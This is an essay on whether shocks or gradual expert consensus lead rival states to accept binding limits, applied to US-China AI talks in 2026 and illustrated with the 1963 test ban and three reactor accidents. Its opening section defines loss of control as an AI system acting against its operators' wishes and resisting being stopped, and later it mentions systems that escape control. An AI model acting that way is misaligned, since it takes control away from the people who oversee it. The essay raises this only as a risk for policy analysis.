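# How states come to take AI risk seriously: sudden shocks or gradual shared belief

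## The two routes and how each is supposed to work

States have sometimes agreed to limit a dangerous technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile defences in 1972. At other times they have understood a danger and done very little about it together. The United States and China now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI), in which they are competing for the lead. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither step limits what either country may build or use. What would lead them to accept binding limits?

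People who want such an agreement tend to expect states to reach it by one of two routes. On the shock route, states act because a sudden, visible event changes what they think is at stake. On the gradual route, they act because experts and officials on each side slowly come to share a view of the danger. Someone who trusts the shock route will draft proposals to have ready for the day after an incident, while someone who trusts the gradual route will spend the same money on meetings between American and Chinese scientists.

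The dangers at issue are misuse, loss of control and military accidents. Misuse means people using AI to do harm, for instance to help make a biological weapon. Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. This worry grows with the prospect of superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. In a military accident, an AI system misreads a situation and starts or widens fighting that nobody wanted.

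### The shock route

The theory behind the shock route comes from the study of American domestic politics. The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health care and transport policy, and in 1984 published an account of why governments take up some problems and ignore others. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Three largely independent streams run through politics. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for policymakers' attention, the policy stream holds proposals developed by specialists inside and outside government, and the political stream holds things like the national mood. Now and then a policy window opens, which is Kingdon's term for a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide.

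In Kingdon's account, someone has to connect problems, proposals and political opportunities. He calls this person a policy entrepreneur, someone who puts time, energy and money into pushing a change through. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath, 2025) describes two ways to do this. The entrepreneur can attach a finished proposal to something policymakers already see as a problem, or use a political moment, such as a change of government, to promote an idea they already favour.

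A window may open because an indicator like the unemployment rate gets worse, or suddenly, through a focusing event. Kingdon used that term loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that catch on, and even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, whose book *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, limited it to disasters. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) restates the definition of a potential focusing event as one that is rare, does harm or suggests that harm could follow, affects a particular community, and comes to the attention of elites and the public at the same moment. Such events are called "potential" because nobody can tell how focal an event was until its effects appear. Birkland's earlier work looked for those effects over two years.

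For a dangerous technology, then, the chain runs roughly as follows:

1. Something sudden happens, and leaders and the public learn of it together.
2. It pushes other business off the agenda.
3. Influential people argue that the event reveals a failure of policy and that worse may follow.
4. An entrepreneur presents an existing proposal as the remedy.
5. The government adopts the proposal before attention moves on.

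An international agreement requires steps 2 to 5 to happen in at least two governments at about the same time, and those governments must draw compatible lessons. Kingdon's theory was built on interviews about American health care, so applying it to international agreements stretches it a long way. Scholars have since extended the framework to authoritarian states and international bodies, but DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and about two-thirds of them dealt with health, governance or the environment. They also report a long-standing complaint that researchers use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on what they mean.

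The response to an event can go wrong at step 3. Birkland notes that the most immediate result of the attacks of 11 September 2001 was the Patriot Act, and that the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks began more than a year later and reported only after the main laws were in place. After the school shootings of the 1990s, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and thin funding for violence-prevention programmes. Congress passed harsher penalties and money for school security because those were measures it had the power to pass. In both cases the shock sped up the adoption of measures that were already available. By the same logic, an AI incident could hasten the adoption of a faster military programme, if that were the available plan.

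So the proposals have to exist beforehand. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that, in policymaking generally, attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, and most windows close before anyone uses them. Kingdon's framework is also weak at explaining long stretches in which nothing changes, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) discusses. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offer one explanation, the policy monopoly, in which a stable group controls how everyone defines an issue and who gets a say in it. Policy stays the same until the group loses that control.

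Writers on AI usually call such an event a warning shot, meaning that it makes a larger future danger vivid without being the catastrophe itself. A capability demonstration, which reveals what a system could do, is a warning shot with no victims. It can still be a focusing event, since Birkland's definition covers events that only suggest harm. But a demonstration may happen inside a laboratory, and experts and officials may then hear of it well before the public does. In that case it looks more like one of Kingdon's symbols. Kingdon's example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine because people already had a vague sense that costs were out of hand. Kingdon thought such symbols more often reinforce something already under way than start it. If capability demonstrations work like that, they need an audience that already half believes in the danger.

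### The gradual route

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argues in *Introduction*, the opening article of an issue of the journal *International Organization*, that governments often learn their interests from experts when they do not understand a problem. The experts who matter most form what Haas calls an epistemic community, a network that governments listen to and whose members share values about the issue, an account of what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

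An epistemic community is a narrower group than "the scientists". On Haas's account, economists as a whole are a profession, but the Keynesians among them could be an epistemic community. Unlike members of an interest group, those of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs. By these criteria, AI researchers in general do not qualify, but a group of them might if they agreed on how loss of control would come about and wanted the same limits.

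The chain starts when officials face a problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate, and in which their success depends on what other states do. They turn to specialists, who give their view of what causes what, who would gain or lose, and which options will not work. Some specialists then gain posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their view becomes part of the routine. Meanwhile the ideas spread to other countries through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contacts, or because officials in one country persuade officials in another. Once governments reason from the same causal account, they may see an interest in coordination that they did not see before. Haas adds that the institutions built along the way can keep cooperation going after the balance of power that first supported it has changed.

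The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is the model case for rival states. Adler (1992) argues that a group of American experts developed the ideas of arms control, that the American government adopted them as its basis for negotiation, and that they spread to the Soviet Union and into the treaty. The expert community did not have to be international from the beginning.

Haas does not claim that expert agreement is enough. Leaders may consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen or to have somebody to blame later, and they may ask for statistics as an excuse to wait. Earlier research that Haas reviews found that contacts between officials of different countries tended to weaken as an issue became politically prominent, which is a bad sign for AI. Experts can also agree that cooperation is not worthwhile. In talks on international commodity agreements, they concluded that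 the parties would not gain jointly from cooperating, and the talks collapsed. For AI, this means that the gradual route requires more than agreement on the danger. Each side must also come to believe that mutual limits would reduce the danger and that it would be better off with them.

Haas's own theory also connects the two routes. Officials do not always notice how little they understand, and Haas writes that it "often takes a crisis or shock" to make them seek help from an epistemic community. A scientific finding that reaches the news can also be the shock itself.

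### Belief, statement, common knowledge and commitment

Both routes describe governments "coming to take a risk seriously", which can mean four different things. A private belief is what an official thinks. A public statement is what the official says, which may differ from the belief because of social or political pressure. Social scientists call this difference preference falsification. Common knowledge exists when everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. A commitment is an undertaking that leaves a government worse off if it does what it might otherwise prefer.

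Suppose American and Chinese officials all privately think a certain kind of AI system is too dangerous to build. If the Americans do not know what the Chinese think, they will expect China to build it, and may build it first. Telling the Americans does not fully solve the problem, because the Chinese officials must also know that the Americans got the message. Otherwise, they will expect the Americans to build the system for fear that China will. Even with full common knowledge, each government might hope to cheat while the other holds back, and only a commitment addresses that risk.

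A leader's public remarks can be a poor guide to a state's policy on AI risk, as the diplomacy of 2026 shows. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a news report on the September summit in Washington, President Donald Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi Jinping said the technology must develop under human control. Yet Trump's government agreed to the incident channel at the summit.

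Shared words are weak evidence as well. After the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May 2026 both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability", and Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that they did not mean the same thing by it. In September the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The Chinese State Council's English text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, went on saying "AI". (The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore a dialogue about AI in general, whatever its name suggests.)

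Then in November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It is a public statement about a shared belief, but it falls short of a commitment.

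### Outcomes and evidence

"Cooperation" is just as elastic as "taking seriously", so comparing cases requires a scale. Five outcomes cover the ground, in order of how far a state ties its own hands:

1. Talks. Officials meet to exchange views and promise nothing beyond meeting.
2. A crisis channel. Governments set up a hotline or named contacts for emergencies.
3. A non-binding declaration. Governments jointly state a principle or an intention, without legal force.
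4. A binding treaty. Governments accept legal obligations.
5. A binding treaty with verification. They also accept some means of checking that the others comply.

On this scale the September dialogue is a 1, the incident channel is a 2, and the Shenzhen understanding is at most a 3. A higher rating does not mean an agreement is more useful, since a hotline that works during a crisis could matter more than a treaty on a minor subject. Even a 4 may not limit what states do, because a treaty may oblige them only to share information, so each case also raises the question of what the agreement actually restricts.

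Evidence for the shock route would show that a government changed its position on a previously stalled proposal soon after an event, and would include records in which officials gave the event as their reason. Signs that the change was already under way would count against it. Haas sets out a "straightforward but painstaking" method for testing the gradual route. The researcher identifies the members of the community, establishes what they believed from early publications and testimony, and traces their contact with decision makers through delegation lists and the authorship of briefing papers. The researcher then asks which other outcomes were realistic and whether the experts prevented them. Haas also calls for comparisons between countries where the community was active and countries where it was not, and between the years before and after it became active.

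A treaty that followed both an alarming event and a decade of expert work is consistent with either route. Researchers can distinguish the routes only by studying cases where a shock came with little preparation, or where experts agreed for years and no shock came.

Famous successes are mostly of the first, uninformative sort, and they mislead in a second way. Suppose that twenty alarming events occur and two of them lead to treaties (the numbers are invented). A historian who studied only the treaties would find a shock behind both and might conclude that shocks produce treaties, even though only one event in ten led to one. Birkland's word "potential" guards against this mistake, because the theory would be true by definition if only events that changed policy counted as "focusing events". Evidence for the gradual route has the same problem. Four of the case studies that Haas introduces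 concern expert communities that helped bring about the outcomes they wanted, and historians seldom study networks of experts whom everyone ignored. A fair test has to compare Chernobyl with Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and the ozone layer with the climate.

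## The Cuban Missile Crisis and the agreements of 1963

People who argue that a scare could bring the United States and China to an agreement on AI usually have the Cuban Missile Crisis in mind. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war after the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Within ten months they had agreed on a hotline between Washington and Moscow and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. But the two governments had been arguing about a test ban for seven years before the crisis, and President Kennedy thought this treaty was within reach before he knew about the missiles, so the crisis may explain less of the treaty than the timing suggests.

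### From Castle Bravo to the end of the moratorium

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), a collection of 65 declassified American documents with commentary, begins with the test's effects. The testers had expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In May, Pentagon analysts concluded that an explosion of this size spread dangerous fallout over some 5,000 square miles. Fallout from the test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to one crew member's death.

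Bravo fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event very well, but for four years afterward none of the three countries with the bomb stopped testing. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised doubts about radioactive strontium in food. President Eisenhower was interested in a halt, partly because the world seemed to regard Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", as he told his National Security Council in May 1954. But he was reluctant to overrule the commission. Official negotiations began in 1955, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958.

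Another surprise, the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, did more to change policy in Washington. Eisenhower then brought scientists into the White House as a formal advisory committee. This is the pattern Haas describes, in which a shock sends officials to the experts. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told the administration that the United States would stay ahead in most classes of weapon under a test ban and could check Soviet compliance, though underground tests would be hard to detect. A few days later the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests.

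The three nuclear powers then sent scientists to a Conference of Experts in Geneva in the summer of 1958. The experts concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished their report, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. All three powers held more tests that autumn before the moratorium began.

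The experts had not settled who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send inspectors. Those questions mattered because an underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and instruments of the time could not always tell the two apart. A country with more small earthquakes would therefore have more doubtful events, and its rival would want more inspections. The experts' agreement held for less than five months, until American scientists announced in January 1959 that new data from U.S. underground tests showed far more doubtful events than the Geneva report had assumed. The Soviet delegation called this a diversion. It was right to challenge the numbers, because an Air Force office had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. The office's work was so secret that no one found the mistake for several years.

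By the spring of 1960 negotiators had regained most of the progress they had lost. They had the outline of a treaty banning all but small underground tests, which would be halted temporarily. They left the number of inspections and the length of the halt to be settled at a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, ending the chance of an agreement in Paris. During a crisis over Berlin in the summer of 1961, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ended the moratorium on testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September and the United States two weeks later. So the two superpower crises before Cuba had both set back efforts to reach a test ban.

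### The case for the shock

There is good evidence that the crisis frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and that they connected their fear with arms control. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) counts ten letters between them during the crisis. In one, Khrushchev wrote of "the abyss of a world nuclear-missile war". On 28 October, the day he agreed to remove the missiles, Khrushchev also proposed more talks on disarmament. Kennedy replied the same day that they might make real progress "as we step back from danger", and put a test ban among his priorities. The State Department's Office of the Historian prints both passages in an *Editorial Note*. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy, later recalled that the crisis left Kennedy "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known" (quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation).

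Frank Barnaby, then director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, took a similar view in Delcoigne's *The Test Ban Treaty* (1973), a set of articles for the treaty's tenth anniversary. He thought the powers reached agreement when they did mainly because they needed to repair relations after Cuba, and that they chose a test ban because so many people were worried about fallout.

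The crisis did more to bring about the hotline than it did to bring about the treaty. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October reached the American embassy in Moscow by messenger at 4:43 p.m. Embassy staff had to translate it before cabling it to Washington, and the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) is marked 7 p.m. Two days later Kennedy replied to a radio broadcast, explaining at the start of the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) that the official text had not yet reached him. The two governments had relied on messengers and radio while trying to avoid a nuclear war, and in June 1963 they agreed on a direct link.

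The hotline is a 2 on the scale of outcomes, like the AI incident channel of September 2026. It is also the kind of agreement a shock should produce most easily, because the crisis had exposed a particular fault, the remedy was cheap, and neither side had to give up a weapon.

### What the two sides had already offered

The treaty's history began before the crisis. The United States had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959 and again in 1961. On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the crisis, American and British negotiators presented the Soviet Union with two draft treaties. One would have banned all tests, and the other, a fallback, would have banned tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, the same three environments that the final treaty covered.

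The Soviet Union rejected both drafts, but a month later Khrushchev sounded more flexible. In his letter of 28 September, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), he said he would sign a ban in the three environments if everyone also stopped underground tests for five years while talks on them continued. He cited the recent Pugwash conference, an unofficial meeting of scientists from both blocs (now called Track 2 talks). Two British scientists had suggested there that unmanned seismic stations could do some of the work of inspectors. American and Soviet participants had approved the idea, and Khrushchev wrote that "the scientists are already in agreement".

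Kennedy discussed the letter with his Soviet experts the next day and taped the conversation. In their edition of the tape, *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues note that a partial ban already seemed the most likely result. Kennedy replied on 8 October, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. He told Khrushchev that his own scientists wanted some inspections and many more stations than Khrushchev had offered, so the scientists agreed less than Khrushchev supposed. He also refused to tie the partial ban to a five-year halt to underground tests. But he thought the two sides were "within striking distance" of the partial ban and proposed finishing it by 1 January 1963. American analysts identified the missiles in Cuba about a week after his reply.

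| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August to early October 1962 | Offers a ban in three environments, with underground tests still allowed, or a total ban with inspections | Will accept the three-environment ban only with a five-year halt underground; offers unmanned stations in place of inspectors |
| December 1962 to January 1963 | Seeks a total ban with 8 to 10 inspections a year; would privately settle for 5 | Offers a total ban with 2 or 3 inspections a year |
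| July 1963 | Accepts the three-environment ban, with underground tests still allowed | Accepts the same, and withdraws its offer of inspections |

The American position on a partial ban hardly changed. The Soviet Union gave way on one point, when Khrushchev stopped asking for an end to underground tests. If the crisis explains the treaty, it has to explain that concession, and the timing fits poorly. In December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, after refusing any for a year, but that was roughly the Soviet offer before late 1961. He said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had given him to understand that the United States would accept about that many. Dean denied saying so. The talks of January 1963 failed over the number, and in March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection. Burr and Montford note that he also kept rejecting a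 partial ban outright until late spring. If fear alone had changed his mind in October, he could have accepted Kennedy's terms in November.

Between March and July, Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, corresponded in secret, and the American editor Norman Cousins held private talks with Khrushchev. At the end of May, 34 US senators proposed a resolution calling for a partial ban. On 10 June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington and promised to hold no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries held none. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt, and on 2 July he publicly proposed a three-environment ban. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, settled the main point that day and had a text before the end of the month. The three governments signed it on 5 August.

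Over the same weeks the Soviet quarrel with China was turning into an open split. Averell Harriman, who led the American team in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate China, which was about to test a bomb and would refuse to sign. Kennedy wanted to restrain the Chinese programme too, and had told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet Union would consider joint action against it, but Khrushchev was not interested. A CIA briefing of 30 July listed the quarrel with China among the Soviet motives, along with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and calming Europe enough to cut defence spending at home. All of these would have been reasons to sign even without the Cuban crisis. Barnaby points out that both countries could also test underground by then, so the treaty required them to give up less.

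Sir Michael Wright, who negotiated for Britain in Geneva from 1959 to 1962, credited both the talks and the crisis for the partial ban. Writing in the same collection as Barnaby, he described four years of "grinding negotiations", to which Cuba added the final push. In his view, the Soviet Union accepted a partial ban because of Cuba, after refusing one three times. He concluded that such moments come sooner or later, and that "the soil should be ready tilled". Wright had some reason to think his own work had mattered, but the documents mostly support his account. The crisis probably made both leaders want an agreement more, and the earlier talks had left them one they could finish in under two weeks. It is impossible to say whether they would have reached it without Cuba, since Kennedy's target date had been seven months before the actual signing.

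Wright was less convinced that scientists would have settled the matter if governments had left them alone. Research on detection moved so quickly that honest advisers had to keep changing their advice, yet politicians had to base lasting policy on that advice. He also noted that governments sometimes controlled what their scientists said.

### What the crisis did not achieve

Both leaders had said they wanted to end all testing. According to an American official history, the LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), this was impossible in 1963 because the two sides could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspected tests, while the Soviet Union said each country's own instruments were enough.

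In January 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year, and Kennedy would have settled for five. Burr and Montford doubt that closing this small gap would have been enough, because there were other problems. Khrushchev believed that inspectors would be spies. He had some reason to, since American officials had talked for years about the value of getting observers into the Soviet Union, and Soviet intelligence had just caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who was passing secrets to Britain and the United States. Khrushchev also worried about what inspectors would find. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Fear of nuclear war did nothing to reduce that worry, and may have made it worse.

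The US Joint Chiefs of Staff could probably have blocked Senate approval of the treaty by opposing it. In return for their support, they asked for an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better means of monitoring other countries. The United States began a new series of underground tests within a week of the signing in Moscow, and the Senate later approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

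By Barnaby's count, the United States and the Soviet Union set off 468 nuclear explosions in the 18 years before the treaty and 382 in the 10 years after it, so the yearly rate rose from about 26 to nearly 40. Both arsenals kept growing, and he found that the treaty had not visibly slowed the arms race, except in very large weapons of doubtful military use. France and China never signed, and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Some underground tests also leaked radioactive material across borders. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) documents a "gentlemen's agreement" between the two superpowers not to criticize each other publicly over these leaks. Diplomats did not complete a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it was still not in force when the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2013) appeared.

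The treaty did protect public health. By 1970 the amount of radioactive strontium reaching the ground was 5 per cent of what it had been in 1963, as Delcoigne notes. The treaty rates a 4 on the scale of outcomes. It had no inspectors or international checks, but it hardly needed them, because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from abroad. The two governments gave up tests that everyone could see, that frightened the public and that they could now do without, but they continued underground tests, which they would have had to trust each other to stop.

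### Cuba as an argument about AI

In a May 2026 interview with The Wire China, the writer Sebastian Mallaby recounted what friends who had worked in the Biden administration told him. They said they would have been happy to discuss AI safety with China as their predecessors had discussed nuclear arms with the Soviet Union, but China had no "muscle memory of the Cuban Missile Crisis". On this view, Chinese people associate catastrophe with political disasters such as the Great Leap Forward, and technology with growing richer. If that is right, China did not learn the caution that the United States and the Soviet Union learned from the crisis.

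Mallaby then spent eight days in China promoting his book about the AI company DeepMind, and had about 30 conversations about AI. People kept bringing up safety before he did. One was a university president who belonged to a group of AI experts advising China's annual political meetings. When Mallaby mentioned this to his translator, the translator agreed that there was "an elite conversation" but saw little willingness in the Communist Party to do anything except accelerate AI development. Mallaby admits that his sample was small. It was also skewed, because he was meeting the audience for a book about AI, at research institutes and technology companies. His evidence refutes the claim that nobody in China cares about AI safety, but we can infer little from it about what the leadership would accept.

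Washington's version also gets the history slightly wrong, because China does remember 1963. Its leaders saw the test ban as a deal between two powers that already had the bomb, aimed at a third that was about to get one, and Kennedy's instructions to Harriman show that they were partly right. A Chinese official who knows this history may hear "let us do what we did after Cuba" as a proposal to freeze the American lead.

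In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published in May 2026, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who heads the AI Policy Network, recounts telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that the two superpowers had needed more than a decade after the Cuban crisis to build up nuclear coordination. (That period extends to agreements like the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.) "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart answered. This is a single remark by an unnamed person, and it may have been only a quip. But the analogy casts China as the side that lost, which could put off even someone who doesn't believe that arms control brought down the Soviet Union. The American and Chinese governments may not agree on the lesson of the crisis.

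Beall still came home thinking that a narrow deal was possible, because many of the officials he met accepted that a dangerous AI system built in either country would threaten both. He proposes a "competition floor", above which the two countries would compete without restraint and below which they would coordinate on the weaponisation of AI and on systems that escape control. Mallaby similarly argues that neither government wants criminals and terrorists to have powerful AI, and that Washington made deals with Khrushchev without trusting him. One of his examples, the International Atomic Energy Agency, predates the Cuban crisis. Both men rely more on common interest than on fear, as the negotiators of 1963 largely did.

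The law professor Jack Goldsmith, who debated the point with Mallaby, doubts that the nuclear comparison works. Nuclear weapons are fairly easy to define and look quite different from civilian reactors. But the same AI system can have both harmless and dangerous uses, so a treaty would have trouble defining what it forbids. The negotiators of 1963 had an easier task, since an atmospheric nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else.

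Another objection is that Kennedy and Khrushchev already knew what a nuclear weapon does. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities in 1945, survivors of Hiroshima had travelled to the United States for treatment in the 1950s, and scientists had measured several hundred test explosions. The crisis could still change the leaders' sense of how easily a war might start. No AI system has done anything comparable to Hiroshima, so an AI incident would have to persuade officials both that a catastrophe is possible and that one is near. A near miss might not persuade them, because officials who doubt that a catastrophe is possible could treat the incident as a software fault.

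This matters most for loss of control, where the worst outcomes are still forecasts, and less for misuse, since AI-assisted cyberattacks already have victims. The history of fallout also suggests that states can act without first seeing a city destroyed. An accident that killed one fisherman, followed by years of measurement and campaigning, turned people against atmospheric testing. But the 1963 treaty came nine years after the accident, and by then governments had found that they could test underground.

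## Three reactor accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Cuban crisis happened once, so nobody can check what the same governments would have done after a different scare. Reactor accidents allow a better comparison. Nuclear fuel melted at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Governments took each accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations that promotes civilian nuclear power and publishes safety standards for it, but only Chernobyl led to new treaties.

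### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania overheated, and part of its core melted. Very little radiation escaped and the accident injured nobody, but about 140,000 people left the area. The accident also hurt the nuclear industry. Customers worldwide ordered eight new nuclear plants that year and cancelled 14 earlier orders.

A presidential commission investigated the Three Mile Island accident, and the US regulator changed its approach to operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979 the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets operating standards, inspects its members' plants and lets members see how they compare. The companies had a selfish reason to police each other, since an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them.

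Three Mile Island changed less abroad. Sigvard Eklund, then head of the IAEA, recommended two treaties, one requiring states to report nuclear accidents and the other arranging for them to help each other. The governments on the agency's board thought guidelines would be enough.

Three IAEA lawyers write in *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) that in the 1960s governments gave up on a treaty about emergency help. After Three Mile Island, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the IAEA to convene governments to write one. The prevailing view was that negotiations would take time, so the agency should start with non-binding guidelines, which might later become the basis of a treaty. It issued guidelines on emergency help in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985.

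The lawyers also explain why nuclear power had few binding international safety rules, although shipping and aviation had long had them. A reactor stays in one country, so other governments treated its safety as that country's business. Three Mile Island gave them little reason to think otherwise, because it had harmed nobody abroad.

### How Chernobyl became law

The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, began during a safety test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the plant's safety equipment until the diesel generators started. To keep the reactor going at low power, the operators pulled out most of its control rods and switched off some safety systems. Early on 26 April 1986, the reactor's power shot up to an estimated hundred times the normal level, and explosions tore the reactor open. The graphite in the core caught fire. Reactors of this type had no steel-and-concrete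 shell to hold in the radioactive gases, as the Austrian jurist Berthold Moser notes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume.

Fallout from Chernobyl spread across Europe. Thirty-one plant workers and firefighters had died by September 1986, and Western European governments said they had lost hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly in contaminated food, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year.

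The Soviet government disclosed nothing for nearly three days. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed for an explanation. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, first spoke about it in public on the 18th day, according to a Radio Free Europe commentary from that June, which the Bulgarian news agency BTA has republished. Honest confusion may explain the first day of the delay, but not the rest. Gorbachev later recalled that officials first told him the reactor was intact, and that the leadership did not realise it had exploded until the evening of 26 April.

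The silence drew attention to a gap in the law, since no general treaty had obliged the Soviet Union to warn anyone. Sweden had learned of the accident from its own instruments. The Soviet Union had helped write guidelines on reporting accidents, but they had made no difference. After Three Mile Island, the board had thought guidelines would be enough, and that view now looked plainly wrong.

The IAEA had two treaties ready for signature within five months of the Chernobyl accident. In early May, the leaders of the big Western economies made proposals on nuclear accidents at their summit in Tokyo. Hans Blix, Eklund's successor at the IAEA, led a five-day visit to the Soviet Union. He said he was satisfied with the candour of Soviet officials, although a colleague said they had supplied no systematic data on radiation levels (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

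After his television address, Gorbachev told Blix in *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev* that the world needed one system for reporting nuclear accidents and another for helping affected countries, and suggested creating both by treaty. He mentioned that nuclear plants around the world had already had 152 emergencies that released radioactivity. This presented the lack of such systems as an international problem, which probably suited him. A draft American reply in the Reagan Library notes that his proposals closely resembled those from Tokyo. Less than a month after the accident, both sides in the Cold War were asking for much the same measures.

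On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to have both treaties drafted. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) includes the minutes of their last session. The experts could work from the existing guidelines, so they spent much of their time on what the duty to report should cover. Many of them wanted it to include accidents with nuclear weapons. The American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, and those instructions changed only at the end. They compromised on an article under which states "may" report other kinds of accident, and the five nuclear powers promised to report them voluntarily.

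The agency's members adopted both treaties by consensus on 26 September. Fifty countries signed that day, including the United States and the Soviet Union. The reporting treaty needed the consent of only three states and took effect a month later. The assistance treaty took effect in February 1987, and Brazil was the first country to ask for help under it that year.

### What the two treaties require

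Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must report "forthwith" what has happened, when and where. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own protective measures. These duties apply only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and the release could matter for radiation safety in another country. The Convention on Assistance lets a state in trouble ask others for help, and they must answer promptly but may refuse.

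Several delegates thought the reporting duty was too weak. Switzerland wanted governments to report any accident that led them to take emergency measures for their own people, because a warning that depended on fallout reaching other countries would hardly be early. Italy objected to letting the state where the accident happened judge whether it was serious enough to report. Argentina complained that the text omitted some of the recommendations in the 1985 guidelines, including those on which events to report. Governments had made the rules binding but narrower than the guidelines.

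The treaty might not have made the Soviet Union speak sooner. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said officials were slow to report the accident because they had not grasped its scale or realised that contamination would cross the border. A government could offer the same excuse under the treaty. Asked what difference the treaty would have made in April, Blix said only that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation", the Los Angeles Times reported.

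### Eight more years for a treaty on safety

Neither convention limits how anyone builds or runs a reactor. Gorbachev had suggested in his letter that there be international checks, "where appropriate", on whether plants followed safety recommendations. But the conference that adopted the conventions declared that each country was responsible for the safety of its own plants. The conventions also did not settle who should pay for damage abroad. The Soviet Union refused to compensate Western countries, arguing that their food restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international mechanism existed for deciding who was liable.

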